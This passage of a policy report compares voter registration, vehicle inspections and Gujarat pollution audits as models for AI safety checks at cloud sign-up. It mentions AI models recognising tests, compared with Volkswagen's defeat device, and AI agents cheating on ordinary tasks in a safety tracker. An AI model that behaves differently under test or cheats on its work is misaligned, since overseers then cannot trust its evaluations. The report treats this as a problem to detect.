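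| Online course | 20.2 applications | 25.6 | +5.4 (2.8) |
| Reminder email | 53.2 | 61.1 | +7.9 (17.8) |
| Reminder with the county's own count | 53.2 | 67.7 | +14.5 (17.8) |

The standard error shows how far an estimate could be off by chance. The course probably helped, although its estimated effect falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The email estimates are so imprecise that the true average effect could be zero. Even the course had little effect in absolute terms. Without it, offices registered about 0.3% of the people on food stamps over the two months, and Hess and colleagues estimate that the course could have added about 600 applications across the state. By comparison, Missouri's offices took 18,332 in September 2008 alone.

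Hess and colleagues had predicted that prompts would work only where staff already treated registration as part of their job, and the results largely fit. The course had no effect in offices that normally submitted fewer than five applications a month, which made up about half the sample. In more active offices, the gain increased with the usual number of applications. The plain reminder also helped only the more active counties, but the email with the county's own count showed no such pattern.

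Neither email mentioned a reward or penalty, because state officials would not agree to anything stronger. The experiment therefore shows the limits of polite reminders, and a warning with consequences might have worked better.

### Licence offices had problems too

The Presidential Commission on Election Administration (2014), which President Obama set up after long queues at the 2012 election, called licence offices "the weakest link in the system", although the merged form should have spared them most of these problems. The Commission wrote that some offices appeared to disregard the law and others obstructed the transfer of registrations to election officials. As a result, some people who thought they had registered at a licence office found at the polling place that they were not on the list.

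The "weakest link" verdict may well be right, but two decades after the Act nobody had the data to confirm it or to say how often offices did not offer registration. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Measuring Motor Voter* (2014) tried to compare each state's licence transactions with the voter registration applications they produced. Only 37 of the 45 jurisdictions under the Act supplied enough data for a basic analysis, and almost none could document the extent to which their licence offices were offering registration. Most county systems in California showed whether a voter's record had changed during a period, but not how many times. Some states did not want to share their figures because they doubted them.

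In *Driving the Vote* (2015), Demos roughly compared states by dividing the number of voter registration applications from licence offices by the number of licences issued. In 2011–12, the ratio ranged from about one application for every two licences to one for every 83. Oklahoma was in the lowest group, with one application for every ten covered transactions.

Oklahoma's figure combines the offer rate with the completion rate, and many of the customers would already have been registered or ineligible, so it does not mean that clerks ignored nine customers out of ten. But the state's procedures did break the law, because drivers had to repeat information they had already given and a change of address made online did not update their voter registration. After Demos approached them, state officials agreed to improve both procedures without a lawsuit.

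Other states had barely begun to comply. In its 2017 follow-up report, Demos described a standard licence application in Connecticut that did not mention voter registration at all. Alabama's Secretary of State acknowledged that the state had never implemented Section 5. Both states signed agreements after the Justice Department threatened to sue. California's licence offices were handing out a separate blank voter form, although Congress had required them to combine voter registration and the licence application in one form.

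### What raised the offer rate

In states that did merge the forms, clerks no longer had to remember to offer registration. Since 2009, customers at Delaware's licence offices have had to choose on a screen whether to register, update their registration or decline before they can finish the licence transaction. Pew reports that the new system cut the time for each registration from 90 seconds to 30 and saved the licence agency about $50,000 a year, which gave the agency its own reason to keep it.

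A cloud company could build a question about safety testing into its sign-up page in the same way. But a badly designed page would affect every customer, whereas a forgetful clerk affects only some. When benefit agencies moved their applications online, many left out voter registration. Merged systems can also repeat a mistake on a large scale, as happened when Oregon later registered ineligible people.

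Naming a responsible official and counting applications regularly also seem to help, although states usually introduced them together with other changes. In 2004 Iowa's benefit agencies appointed a voter registration supervisor in every local office, began weekly reports and sent forms to clients who moved. Kavanagh and colleagues found that applications from August to June rose from 382 before the changes to 12,142 after them. The later period included a presidential election, but so did the same months of 2000–01, when the total was only 1,519. Iowa made these changes without a lawsuit, though nobody can say how much each one contributed.

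Counts are much less useful if nobody acts on them or if they measure the wrong thing. Pew praised North Carolina for its detailed yearly figures on voter registration at every type of office. But in 2015 Demos and its partners sued the state because people who had tried to register at licence offices were missing from the rolls. A count of the forms that reach election officials leaves out any that are lost on the way.

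Missouri's settlement required better records. Each office had to report every month how many people visited, how they answered the voter registration question and how many completed forms it sent on. The figures went to the plaintiffs' lawyers, who could spot an office with many visitors and few forms and take the matter back to court. Publishing each office's figures would let other outsiders make the same comparison, though none of these cases tested the effect of publication alone.

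Those figures mattered in large part because states could be sued. The Justice Department filed only four Section 7 cases between 2000 and 2014, but the Act also lets people sue if a state violates their rights and fails to correct the problem after notice. By Hess's count, 23 states, more than half of those under the Act, had faced court orders or signed compliance agreements since 2000.

O'Neal could sue because the office had failed to offer registration to her personally, and the judge rejected the argument that she could have registered elsewhere. It is less clear who would sue over a missing AI safety check. If a cloud company failed to ask for a safety report, the people at risk might be patients who had never seen the sign-up page and did not know the company should have asked. A legislature would have to specify who could enforce the duty and give those enforcers access to the company's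 records.

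## What changed when registration became automatic?

An eligible driver who does nothing at the licence counter stays unregistered under Motor Voter but is added to the voter roll under automatic registration. Oregon was the first state to introduce automatic registration, in January 2016, and by August 2026 the MIT Election Data and Science Lab counted 24 states and the District of Columbia with some version of it. These systems accounted for about a quarter of registration transactions before the 2024 election.

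### Three designs

Before 2016, clerks at Oregon's licence offices asked customers whether they wanted to register to vote. If a customer agreed, the clerk printed a card with the customer's details on it for her to sign, and the office sent the signed card to county election officials.

**Opting out at the counter.** In this design, often called "front-end", the clerk treats registration as the default but lets the customer refuse. From 2017 to 2020, Colorado's clerks said they would use a customer's information to register them "if that's ok with you". The default was weak because refusing was quicker than agreeing, which led to more questions, including ones about citizenship, party and primary ballots.

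**Opting out by post.** Here, in the "back-end" design, the licence office does not ask about voting at all. Oregon DMV's *After-Action Report Regarding Oregon Motor Voter Issues* (2024), from the state's licence office, describes the steps:

1. A customer shows identity documents, and a clerk records which ones she used.
2. If a document proves US citizenship and she is old enough, the computer system selects her for registration.
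3. The system holds her record for two days so that staff can correct it, then sends it to state election officials.
4. Election officials post her a letter. She can decline, choose a party or ignore it.
5. If she has not replied after three weeks, they register her without a party.

### Colorado changes the default

In May 2020, Colorado switched some customers from the counter design to the postal one. Grimmer and Rodden (2022), in *Changing the Default*, studied monthly licence-office data from before and after the change.

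In Colorado in 2017 and 2018, around 70% of unregistered customers declined to register at the counter. Some were ineligible, but only about 6% of the state's residents are noncitizens, so most eligible customers probably declined too. Grimmer and Rodden suggest that many were in a hurry, meant to register later or wrongly believed they were already registered. In a 2020 national survey, more than 20% of people who said they were registered were not.

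The postal design applied only to the about 35% of unregistered customers whose documents proved citizenship, and very few of them later opted out. Staff still asked the other 65% at the counter whether they wanted to register. Many of these customers were renewing a licence and did not need to bring proof of citizenship.

The registration rate among all unregistered customers almost doubled, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado's Automatic Voter Registration System Doubles Registration Rate, Reduces Costs to Taxpayers* (2022). By a rough calculation, the overall rate would also nearly double, from 30% to about 55%, if the postal system registered all of the 35% and three in ten of the others agreed at the counter. The new default could account for nearly all of the increase, although the 2020 presidential election may also have contributed.

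Automatic updates also helped people who were already registered. In the second half of 2018, about a third of registered customers who declined an address update had an outdated address on the roll. That was roughly 17,500 people a month, or more than 200,000 a year, whose records Colorado now corrected without their agreement.

### Did more people vote?

McGhee, Hill and Romero (2021), in *The Registration and Turnout Effects of Automatic Voter Registration*, used several methods to isolate the effect of automatic registration and found that it raised registration substantially. The new registrants were less likely to vote than other registrants, but enough of them voted to raise turnout among eligible citizens. As with Motor Voter, the effect grew over time.

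The effects also differed by design. Movement Advancement Project's *Automatic Voter Registration Best Practices in the States* (2022), which favours the postal design, summarises the estimates as follows.

| Design | Increase in registration | Increase in turnout among eligible voters |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out at the counter | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Opt-out by post | 8.1% | 3.3% |

It is unclear from the summary whether these figures are percentages or percentage points. If they are points, the rise in turnout was about two-fifths of the rise in registration under both designs, close to Knack's long-run estimate for the early motor voter programmes. The comparison also uses few states, because only six had chosen the postal design by 2022.

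In *Happy birthday*, Seljan and Gronke (2023) compared registration and voting rates among people in Oregon and California whose birthdays fell shortly before or shortly after the registration deadline. Driving licences in both states expire on the holder's birthday, so people with birthdays just before the deadline were more likely to have passed through the automatic system in time to vote. Otherwise the two groups should be much alike. This design avoided comparing whole states, whose turnout can change because of a close race for governor or an influx of new residents. Seljan and Gronke also allowed for people who would have registered at the licence office under the older rules.

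A comparison of Oregon and California found that automatic registration raised turnout, more under Oregon's postal design than under California's counter design. With only one state for each design, the gap could partly reflect other differences between the states, but it agrees with the estimates from McGhee and colleagues. The MIT Lab's explainer reports the opposite argument, that counter systems do more for turnout because the people they register are more likely to vote. But many of those people might have registered and voted anyway, in which case they add little to turnout.

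### Voters who moved house

The clearest evidence about turnout concerns people who were already registered. California checks its voter rolls against change-of-address requests filed with the Postal Service. If a voter has moved within her county, election officials update her registration and send her a card, and the new address stands unless she objects.

Federal law restricts such address updates in the 90 days before an election. Orange County's last update before the November 2018 election therefore covered people who moved before 15 June but missed those who moved later that month. Kim (2022), in *Automatic Voter Reregistration as a Housewarming Gift*, used this cut-off to compare 3,294 June movers whose addresses the county had updated with 2,291 whose addresses it had not. Turnout was 64.0% in the first group and 58.1% in the second. After adjusting for age, voting history and other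 differences, Kim estimated that the update raised turnout by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.2).

The second group also included people who had moved in early June and reported their new address themselves. These people are more likely to vote, so Kim thinks the estimate is probably too low. The card may also have worked partly as a reminder of the election. But it had no detectable effect on people who moved within the same precinct, which suggests that the reminder does not explain the whole effect.

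Turnout rose by 8.1 points among Republicans and 7.4 points among people registered with neither major party. Among Democrats, the increase was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This counts against the common belief that easier registration mainly helps Democrats, although the confidence intervals for the two parties overlap and Kim could not fully explain the gap. Orange County was also traditionally conservative and had several fiercely contested races that year.

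Kim's estimate does not show what happens when a state registers someone for the first time. The people in this study had already registered once, and nearly three-quarters of them had voted in 2016. People who have never registered may be less interested in voting.

### The menu in Oregon's licence offices

Oregon's postal design depended on clerks recording the right document. Until July 2020, clerks typed in the kind of document, and staff checked every day that nobody with legal immigration status had been marked as a citizen. A new computer system then replaced typing with a drop-down menu, partly to shorten transactions.

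In January 2021 Oregon began issuing standard licences without requiring proof of legal presence, and the licence office added many foreign documents to the menu clerks used to record what a customer had shown. "US passport" and "US birth certificate" were among the default choices. Clerks sometimes selected "US passport" when the customer had shown something else, and the system then sent the customer's record to election officials as a proven citizen's.

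A second clerk checked each customer's documents against a paper form, but this happened before the first clerk chose from the menu, so it could not catch the mistake. State law also barred the office from keeping copies of documents submitted for a standard licence, so the form was the only evidence of what the customer had shown.

The first 1,259 errors came from 387 employees in 49 of the state's 59 field offices, or about three errors per employee over more than three years. With errors spread so widely, the fault was plainly in the system rather than in a few careless clerks. Oregon DMV blamed its own leadership for putting speed ahead of accuracy and never auditing the process.

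### Six weeks before election officials heard

The investigation began on 29 July 2024, when the Institute for Responsive Government, an outside group, phoned Oregon's transport department to ask how automatic registration was going and whether it ever saw errors. Staff at the licence office and the elections office had noticed fewer than three errors a year, and had corrected each as an isolated mistake.

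The licence office learned of improper registrations around 1 August, a spokesman told OPB (2024), Oregon's public broadcaster. The office rearranged the menu on 18 August but did not tell the state's elections director about the wider problem until 12 September, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. The public learned of the problem the next day.

The count kept growing as more than 100 of the office's employees reviewed about 1.4 million records, using computer filters to select roughly 130,000 to check by hand.

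| Date | Total found | What the latest checks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2024 | 306 | A subset of records marked "US passport" |
| 23 September 2024 | 1,259 | The 130,000 records checked by hand |
| 7 October 2024 | 1,561 | Records missed by the first search, and people from American Samoa |
| July 2025 | About 1,800 | Further reviews |
| 7 October 2026 | 1,952 | Further reviews |

Staff found one gap in the review almost by accident. In late September 2024, a customer seeking a commercial licence showed immigration documents, and a manager noticed that the same person's 2021 record listed a US passport. The review should have included that record, but technicians discovered that the search had missed a separate table where the system had saved some transactions. This discovery revealed 123 more errors. In Oregon DMV's *DMV completes After-Action Report following Oregon Motor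 Voter data error* (2024), the head of the licence office admitted that her earlier confidence in the review had been "misplaced".

A newspaper's question also revealed that the licence office had wrongly classed people from American Samoa as citizens since 2016. They can hold US passports, but they are US nationals, not citizens, so they cannot vote in most elections. The office identified 178 mistaken records and could not determine the status of another 249 people.

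### How Oregon repaired the system

Governor Tina Kotek paused automatic registration in October 2024 and restarted it in February 2025. By then, monthly reviews had found no further errors since November, and the audit firm Deloitte had reported on the office's data, according to the local broadcaster KTVZ.

The licence office had put the menu in alphabetical order and added a prompt asking clerks to confirm any document that proved citizenship. It also planned separate screens for documents that do and do not prove citizenship. Managers began checking transactions every day. *Oregon Motor Voter Updates* (Lujan Valerio and Moreno Cifuentes, 2025) reports that the elections office now also confirms daily that it has received every file the licence office sent, checks a random sample each month and reviews the process yearly.

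An outside audit in July 2025 found that the controls were in place, with some gaps. Oregon DMV's *Oregon Motor Voter Registration Status* reported no new citizenship errors in transactions made since the repairs. Older errors were harder to clear, and staff found 12 more of them in October 2025, according to Oregon DMV's *Voter Registration Status Report* (2025).

### How large was the error?

Oregon automatically registered 1,952 people who had not proved they were eligible, though many have since confirmed that they are citizens. The Oregon Secretary of State's *DMV Automatic Voter Registration Error* puts the error at 0.05% of registered voters. Forty-four of them had voted, many legally. By comparison, more than 2.3 million people in the state returned ballots in 2024. The state has closed all 44 investigations and says the votes could not have changed any result.

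Errors as a share of all registered voters are a poor measure of the system's accuracy, because many of those voters registered in other ways or before the menu changed. By early October 2024, staff had found 1,382 menu errors among the 1.4 million records under review, or about one in 1,000. Even this rate makes the check look more accurate than it was, because most customers were citizens, and a clerk could hardly register a citizen wrongly by choosing "US passport". Oregon has not published the most useful figure, which is the share of customers without proof of citizenship whom clerks recorded as having it.

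New Jersey had a larger failure with a counter system. Between June 2023 and June 2024, about 6,600 people answered "no" on a keypad when asked whether they were US citizens, and the software registered them anyway. Officials fixed the fault in June 2024, but Governor Mikie Sherrill, who took office in 2026, learned of it only in July 2026 (Warren, 2026, *Software glitch allowed nearly 400 non-US citizens to vote in NJ*). A preliminary analysis found that fewer than 400 of these people had voted. New Jersey has about 6.9 million registered voters (Mulvihill, 2026, *6,600 noncitizens registered to vote after error in New Jersey*), so the mistaken registrations made up about 0.1% of the roll. Sherrill blamed a contractor's software, but the contractor disputes her account, according to The Jersey Vindicator.

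### The case for and against

Supporters of automatic registration argue that it brings in people who would otherwise stay off the rolls and keeps addresses current. Movement Advancement Project adds that the postal design is safer for noncitizens, because the office can screen them out by their documents and never asks them a question they might misunderstand. If the office still registers a noncitizen by mistake, that person has not falsely claimed to be a citizen, which can lead to prosecution or deportation. Oregon has said it will not refer anyone for prosecution because of its error.

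The screening argument depends on accurate records, as Oregon found. Opponents also object that the state should not register people who have not asked, and that a letter gives them no real chance to refuse. Colorado's low opt-out rate cannot settle this, because people who never open the letter don't opt out, whether or not they want to be registered. The objection has some force because registration can have consequences, such as jury service in places that draw jurors from the voter roll. For most eligible people, though, an unwanted registration does little harm, and the evidence that automatic registration adds voters is now stronger than the evidence that the original Act did.

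The risk to ineligible people is more serious, so a state that uses the postal design should check its citizenship records before it sends them. Oregon stopped doing this check systematically in 2020.

### What a default does to the four factors

Making registration the default mainly raises the completion rate. In Colorado, about 30% of unregistered customers agreed to register at the counter, but nearly everyone in the postal system stayed registered. The offer rate should rise too, because no clerk has to remember to ask. Coverage changes much less, since the system can register only people who visit the host and show the right documents. Alaska improved coverage by attaching registration to a different host, the yearly payment from the state's oil fund. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, says the payment reaches more than 90% of residents.

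Accuracy now depends on the host's data rather than on a signed statement from the voter. In the figures from Colorado and Oregon, completion more than triples among people with the right documents while accuracy falls by perhaps a tenth of a percentage point, so the product of the two rises sharply. But the formula gives every error the same weight. Registering a noncitizen can put that person at legal risk and damage trust in elections, so even a very small error rate can force a state to stop the system.

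A cloud company could likewise fill in a safety report for each customer from its own records and file it unless the customer objected. Almost every customer would have a report, but the company could not rely on customers to catch mistakes. The noncitizens whom Oregon registered had a strong reason to return the letter, but many registrations still went through. A firm whose automatic report made its product look safer than it was would have a reason not to correct it.

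## What happens when the attached check can be failed?

A firm could fail an AI safety check that was a condition of a contract or an account, whereas voter registration has no comparable test to fail. The closer precedent is the vehicle inspection that many places require before they renew a car's registration, which a car can fail because of faulty brakes.

Until the end of 2024, a car in Texas had to pass inspection before its owner could renew the registration. The state did not have to look for people who skipped the inspection, because their registration ran out and they could no longer drive legally. Tying inspection to registration keeps the completion rate high, but it also means that nearly everyone involved wants the car to pass, since the owner needs the certificate and the garage wants repeat business.

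A car that fails an emissions test does not always leave the road. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) describes the owner's options in New York State. She can have the car repaired and then retested at any licensed garage. If it still fails after she has spent more than $450 on repairs, she can get a one-year exemption. After that, she can scrap it or sell it somewhere with weaker rules.

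### Do inspections prevent harm?

Massachusetts began inspecting cars in 1926, and from 1966 the federal government withheld highway money from states that did not do the same. Congress gave states more freedom in 1976, and many have since dropped their programmes. New Jersey ended safety inspections in August 2010 but kept its emissions tests.

Hoagland and Woolley, in *It's No Accident*, used New Jersey's repeal to estimate the inspections' effect. They searched federal records of about 552,000 fatal crashes from 2000 to 2015 for those in which a mechanical failure played a part. They assigned each crash to the states where the vehicles were registered, since a car inspected in one state can crash in another.

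No neighbouring state had followed New Jersey's earlier record closely enough to make a good comparison, so Hoagland and Woolley built a "synthetic" New Jersey. This was a weighted average of states that had kept their inspections, with weights chosen to match the real state before the repeal. For yearly deaths from car failure, the mix was about 41% Massachusetts, 32% Virginia and 26% Rhode Island. If inspections had been saving lives, deaths in the real New Jersey should have risen above those in the synthetic one after 2010. The real state had slightly fewer deaths, and the difference was not statistically significant. When they repeated the exercise, pretending each time that a different state had repealed its inspections, New Jersey's result did not stand out.

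This is good evidence against a large benefit and weaker evidence against a small one. Deaths from car failure are rare, so the monthly figures fluctuate a lot, and the synthetic state matched them only loosely. The study also leaves out nonfatal crashes. A newspaper analysis covered in Claims Journal's *No Rise in New Jersey Crashes Despite End of DMV Safety Inspections* (2014) included these and found that vehicle malfunctions accounted for about 2% of crashes both before and after the repeal. The analysis had no comparison state, but if the 2% is roughly right, even a perfect inspection could prevent only about one crash in 50.

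Earlier studies tended to find that vehicle inspections saved lives, while later studies tended to find that they did not. Hoagland and Woolley cite Keeler's 1994 suggestion that inspections worked into the late 1970s and then stopped mattering, probably because cars had become more reliable. The repair trade disagrees, and Auto Care Association's *Vehicle Safety Inspection* points out that road deaths in Mississippi rose from 607 in the year before the state repealed inspections to 677 in the year after. However, deaths were rising across the country at the time, and the count includes crashes caused by drunk driving and speeding, which inspections would not have prevented.

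Texas ended safety inspections for non-commercial vehicles on 1 January 2025 (Texas Department of Public Safety, *Vehicle Safety Inspection Program Changes Now in Effect*, 2025). Owners in 17 urban counties still needed a passing emissions test before they could register a car (Texas DMV, *Reminder*, 2024). The state kept charging everyone the $7.50 inspection fee, which it renamed the "inspection program replacement fee". The money goes to general revenue, a clean air account and a highway fund (Community Impact, *Texas vehicles will no longer need safety inspections beginning Jan 1*, 2024).

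Emissions tests are harder to abolish because states rely on them to meet federal air-quality rules. In *Follow Up Testimony*, Collin (2026) told Vermont legislators that a federal judge had blocked New Hampshire's repeal of its annual inspections after challengers argued that the state lacked federal approval. The case for emissions tests is also better, at least where cars are old. In California, repairs prompted by failed tests reduced local air pollution, but the reduction was large enough to matter only for cars from 1985 or earlier.

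An inspection may continue even after the faults it looks for have become rare. An AI check would probably need a review date, because AI products change much faster than cars.

### Why New York's garages passed bad cars

New York fixes the price of an emissions test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the years Bennett and colleagues studied. Garages could therefore win customers by passing their cars, but not by charging less. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and an older car can bring a garage more than $2,000 a year in servicing and repairs.

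Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. For each garage, they counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. After controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood, they found that each additional rival was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate. Because only 7% of cars failed, that rise is equivalent to about one fewer failure for every 80.

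Busy districts might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, so Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that cheating would explain better. Some garages belong to city governments, universities or utilities and test only their own fleets. They have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Pass rates rose more with competition at newly opened garages, which badly need customers, than at established ones.

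The most convincing comparison is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before plugging in the test equipment. This also resets the computer's self-checks, which take some driving to complete, and a car with too many incomplete self-checks cannot pass. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older ones. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points among the older cars, but competition had almost no effect among the newer ones. Allowing one fewer incomplete check seems to have removed much of the opportunity to cheat.

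Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, equal to about 2% of the failures garages recorded. They do not regard the result as definitively causal, because garages choose where to open. The estimate also leaves out cheating that would happen even without local competition. They cite earlier studies of the older tailpipe test, which suggest that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently.

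All this happened under fairly active supervision. In 2010 alone, state officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, suspended 109 licences and revoked 66.

### Borrowed exhaust in Mexico City

Since 1990, cars in Mexico City have needed an emissions test twice a year. A car that passes gets a windscreen sticker, and police can stop and fine drivers without one. By 2003, computers read the emissions directly, so technicians could not type in a false figure, and cameras let the public watch the testing centres.

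However, technicians typed in the car's registration details, and for a bribe they would test a clean "donor" car and record the result under the dirty car's number plate. When newspaper reporters took a car with excessive emissions to seven centres in 2002, six gave them a certificate for a "tip" of $5 to $40.

Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, used official records for 2003 to find signs of donor cars at 63 of the city's 80 centres. Two readings from the same car resemble each other more than readings from different cars do. If an old saloon and a new pickup are tested one after the other in the same lane and show almost identical levels of several gases, both readings probably came from one car. Oliva therefore measured how closely each reading resembled the one before it, after allowing for the characteristics of the cars.

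This test identifies centres that cheat but not individual drivers. To estimate how many drivers paid bribes, Oliva used the centres with little sign of cheating to estimate how often each type of car passes honestly, then looked for excess passes at the others. The published version, Oliva (2015), reports that 9.6% of car owners paid about $20 to get round the emissions test. The working paper gives the same figure as a minimum, and only for owners of older cars. The bribe was little more than the official $16 fee and much less than the smallest fine, about $79.

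Ending the bribes might have cost more than it was worth. Oliva simulated a policy that ended cheating and made retests more expensive. It avoided 1,443 tons of pollution and prevented deaths, a benefit valued at about $1.5 million, but it cost car owners about $3.7 million. The calculation is rough and omits other benefits of cleaner air.

### Trying again until the car passes

Some owners of dirty cars did not need to bribe anyone. A car's emissions vary from one test to the next, drivers in Mexico City could retest as often as they liked within a two-month window, and every second retest was free. If a car has probability *p* of passing any single test, and the results are independent, its chance of passing at least once in *n* attempts is:

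**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

A car with a 30% chance of passing each test has an 83% chance of getting a certificate within five attempts. Oliva cites evidence from Phoenix, Arizona, that many passes on a retest mean little. Of the cars there that failed once and then passed, 32% would have failed another test straight away, compared with 8% of those that passed first time.

A host can reduce this problem by limiting attempts or by recording every result instead of only the last. It would need to do the same for AI systems, because many of them give different answers to the same question.

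### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

In New York and Mexico City, cheating required the help of whoever ran the test. Volkswagen cheated without that help by installing software in its diesel models that monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During an official lab test, a car runs on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds while the steering wheel hardly moves. When the software detected this pattern, it ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to up to 40 times the US limit.

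The laboratory's readings were correct and nobody there had to lie about them, but the car hardly ever behaved the same way outside a test. A garage that inspects a car by reading the car's computer, as New York's garages do, would have had little chance of noticing the difference.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported the gap after fitting portable measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after US regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

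The regulators had leverage because Volkswagen could not sell the new models without their certificate. But they knew what to ask only because somebody had measured the cars' emissions outside the official test. AI models can sometimes recognise a test, so it would make sense to check their behaviour outside the official test too.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep testers honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

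Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the existing arrangement. For the other, they made four changes over two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
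- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

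The researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% were. The table shows that the auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| Soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
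|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants it was assigned to under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

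Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with assigned auditors. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's pattern of enforcement, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where emissions were over ten times the limit.

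The reform did not raise the completion rate. In both groups, about three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, even though the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Some were exempt or had shut down, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that unusually dirty plants under the old system were deliberately avoiding the audit.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, and call both figures tentative. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015. The new rules also require rechecks, according to J-PAL's announcement of the reform, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that auditors now receive a predetermined fee. The experiment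 lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains could shrink if the recheckers began to collude with the auditors.

### Who chooses, who pays and who rechecks

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also give reasons to think that the changes would work poorly alone.

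When a firm chooses its own tester, testers gain business by being known as lenient. New York let drivers go to any licensed garage, and garages competed for business by passing cars. Rechecks alone may not outweigh the reward for leniency, but assigning testers at random removes it.

An auditor paid from a central fund has less to fear from an angry client. But if the fee does not cover the cost of the work, even an assigned auditor has a reason to skip the measurements and invent the results.

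Without rechecks, an assigned and well-paid auditor could still keep the fee and do nothing, or take a bribe as well. The colleges in Gujarat were suited to rechecking partly because the rules barred them from auditing these plants, so they had no future business to protect. After Volkswagen, rechecks should also be done in ordinary use, on a product obtained the way any customer would get it.

New York City's hiring law meets none of these conditions, because employers commission their own bias audits and nobody routinely repeats them. An AI check at cloud sign-up could meet all three if the cloud company or a regulator assigned the tester, a levy on every customer paid the fees, and a second tester occasionally tested the finished product without telling the firm.

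Random assignment would be harder for AI than for smokestacks. An auditor can measure a boiler's emissions in a day, but a tester may need weeks to understand how a hospital's note-taking assistant handles patient records. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they must first learn a client's business. Longer assignments would save time, but they would also give the tester and the firm longer to become friendly, so the rechecks would matter more.

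## What can a short check show about a deployed AI system?

A thorough test of an AI product can take weeks, while filling in a purchase form, submitting an app or opening a cloud account takes minutes. At that point a host could ask for any of four things, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. A declaration. The firm states which model its product uses, what the product does and who has tested it.
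2. Proof of an earlier evaluation. The firm points to a test result that somebody has published or signed.
3. Proof of identity. The firm or its supplier shows that the model now running is the one in that test result.
4. A fresh test. The host, or a tester it appoints, runs the finished product on new tasks and counts the failures.

A declaration takes almost no effort, but it contains only what the firm knows and is willing to state. It is mostly useful later, because it gives investigators a statement to check and a person who must answer for it, as the signature on a voter registration form does.

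A link can be enough to prove that a model was evaluated earlier. The security company Gray Swan writes its own safety tests, runs new models on them and publishes every result in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. By early December 2026 the tracker had reports on 78 model releases, and a host could confirm in a minute that a report exists.

But the report must cover the exact model and the relevant risk. One of Gray Swan's tests measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, cheat on ordinary work. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a form that lists only "Gemini 4" doesn't show which rate applies. Only 20 models had a result on that test. Gray Swan also tested each model without the instructions and patient records that an app maker adds to build something like the hospital's note-taking assistant.

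A firm can also report the wrong model in good faith. *Model substitution* means serving a different or altered model under the name of the one that was evaluated or sold. A host or reseller can save money this way, and its customers see only the text it returns. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. One reseller's services labeled GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from the official versions' answers.

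### Comparing a host's answers with a trusted copy

A customer can look for substitution without seeing inside the host's computers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works in five steps:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. The main experiments asked models to continue short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the host, using the same settings.
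3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
4. Calculate the distance between the two samples with the formula below.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with both samples drawn from the trusted copy. If the host's distance is larger than nearly all of these, chance is a poor explanation for it.

**distance = average match within the trusted sample + average match within the host's sample − 2 × average match between the two samples**

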